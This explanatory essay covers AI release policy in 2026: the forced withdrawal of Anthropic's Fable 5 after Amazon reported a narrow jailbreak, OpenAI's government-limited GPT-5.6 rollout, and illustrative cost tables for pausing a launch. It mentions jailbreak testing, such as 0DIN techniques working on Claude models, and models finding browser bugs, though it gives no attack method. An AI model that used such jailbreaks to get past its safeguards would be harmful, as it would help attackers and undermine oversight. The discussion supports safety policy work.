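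Carlini's warning was about what the model could do rather than a gap in its safeguards, so blocking one technique wouldn't have addressed it. Giving the model to defenders first let them repair their software while Anthropic built classifiers for a public version. By June Carlini was in Washington with a team arguing for Fable 5's return. This was consistent with his earlier advice because Fable 5 had safeguards designed to block the abilities that had worried him.

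Such caution can be reasonable even if it looks unnecessary years later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 2019. Techzine now finds it laughable to think the model was more than a toy, but OpenAI didn't have that hindsight, and staging the release delayed public access to the full model by only a few months.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit, citing security concerns. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

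No public account links this request to a particular jailbreak. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach its Critical threshold, so OpenAI's policy didn't require the safeguards it reserves for Critical models. The model discovered bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but in OpenAI's tests it didn't turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks.

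OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it accepted the limit as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. It didn't want the arrangement to become the long-term default, because the limit kept the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI's tests supported this concern, since they suggested that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's shutdown. But OpenAI made the decision two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's model off the market.

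The limited release was far less disruptive than Fable 5's withdrawal. No customer had built its work around GPT-5.6, and the administration cleared a wider release within two weeks. OpenAI also used the time to check whether its safeguards blocked ordinary work. The case is good evidence that a developer can limit a launch with little disruption, but not of how a developer weighs a partner's warning, because no partner finding was involved.

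Hosts can help limit a release to approved customers. Quartz reported that approved companies could reach GPT-5.6 through Amazon Bedrock, among other routes, and that Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. A host that already knows its customers can enforce those approvals, but the developer's restriction does little if the host lets in anyone who asks.

### Whether recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt all launches

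On 12 June Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon found, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak of that kind.

The premise is well supported. When 0DIN tried its known techniques on three Claude models, some worked on each model. If the rule covered every narrow jailbreak, Anthropic's conclusion would follow.

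But officials hadn't proposed such a rule in public. They were worried about the strength of the Mythos model behind Fable 5's safeguards. A rule limited to models that strong would have left most products on sale in June, but it would cover more of them each year as other developers caught up. By September OpenAI had a model it rated Critical, and a strict rule would have stopped that model's launch too.

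Severity is a better test than narrowness. A jailbreak that helps only with attacks on hospital equipment is narrow, but it could justify a recall if it works reliably and no other tool offers the same help. Anthropic's argument shows that the government needs a severity threshold, but not that narrow jailbreaks are never serious enough for a recall. Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

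The argument is weaker before launch, because the developer can wait without recalling anything. But repeated short delays can have the same effect as a ban. If testers find a new narrow jailbreak every week and each repair takes ten days, a developer that waits for every repair will never launch. A developer should delay only for findings that pass the cost test above, and repair the rest after release.

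### Whether a developer should pause while it checks

On 12 June officials told Anthropic to take its models down that day or face a ban on foreign users. Their reasoning was partly sound, because a developer can't know that a finding is harmless until it has checked, and attackers may use the technique in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for the company's own research. When monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. But pausing an internal experiment mainly delays OpenAI's own work, while withdrawing Fable 5 interrupted customers' work.

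The invented numbers from the two calculations show how much this difference matters. Before the launch, AWS's unchecked warning has a 25% chance of being serious, and launching with a serious flaw causes $100 million of expected harm. Anthropic can start the ten-day repair immediately and do the two checks during the first three days.

| What Anthropic does | Benefit lost | Expected harm | Total cost |
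|---|---|---|---|
| Launches on schedule | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
| Waits ten days for the repair | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Waits three days, then decides | $13.7 million | $4.8 million | $18.5 million |

The three days of checking cost $9 million. Anthropic waits another seven days when the checks confirm a warning, which happens 22.5% of the time and adds an average of $4.7 million across all warnings. The checks miss a serious flaw in about 4.8% of cases, which accounts for the remaining harm. Waiting for the checks is still the cheapest choice, so the officials' position holds before launch, as long as the pause is short.

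Suppose the warning arrives two days after launch. Customers have built the model into their work, so taking it offline for three days would cost $30 million, or $10 million a day. The chance of misuse in those three days is 1.5%, and the warning still has a 25% chance of being serious. Withdrawing the model would avoid $7.5 million of expected harm, so Anthropic should keep it on sale while it checks. If attackers were already using the technique and the chance of misuse in those days was 20%, withdrawal would avoid $100 million of expected harm and would clearly be worth it.

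The officials could reply that $2 billion is far too low for a model like Mythos. If the extra harm were $10 billion, a three-day withdrawal would avoid $37.5 million and be worth its cost even if nobody had used the technique yet. The dispute in June was therefore largely about how much extra harm the jailbreak might allow. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggested a low figure. According to Hindustan Times, independent researchers who analysed Amazon's report also concluded that Amazon hadn't fully jailbroken the model or used it to write the code needed for a cyberattack. But the published results didn't show what the technique could do on harder code.

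A short pause would have been easier to justify if officials had tied it to that question and set an end date. It also could have covered only part of the product. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8 all requests to review or repair code for three days while its staff and government experts tried the technique on harder targets. Programmers would have had a weaker model for those days, while everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.
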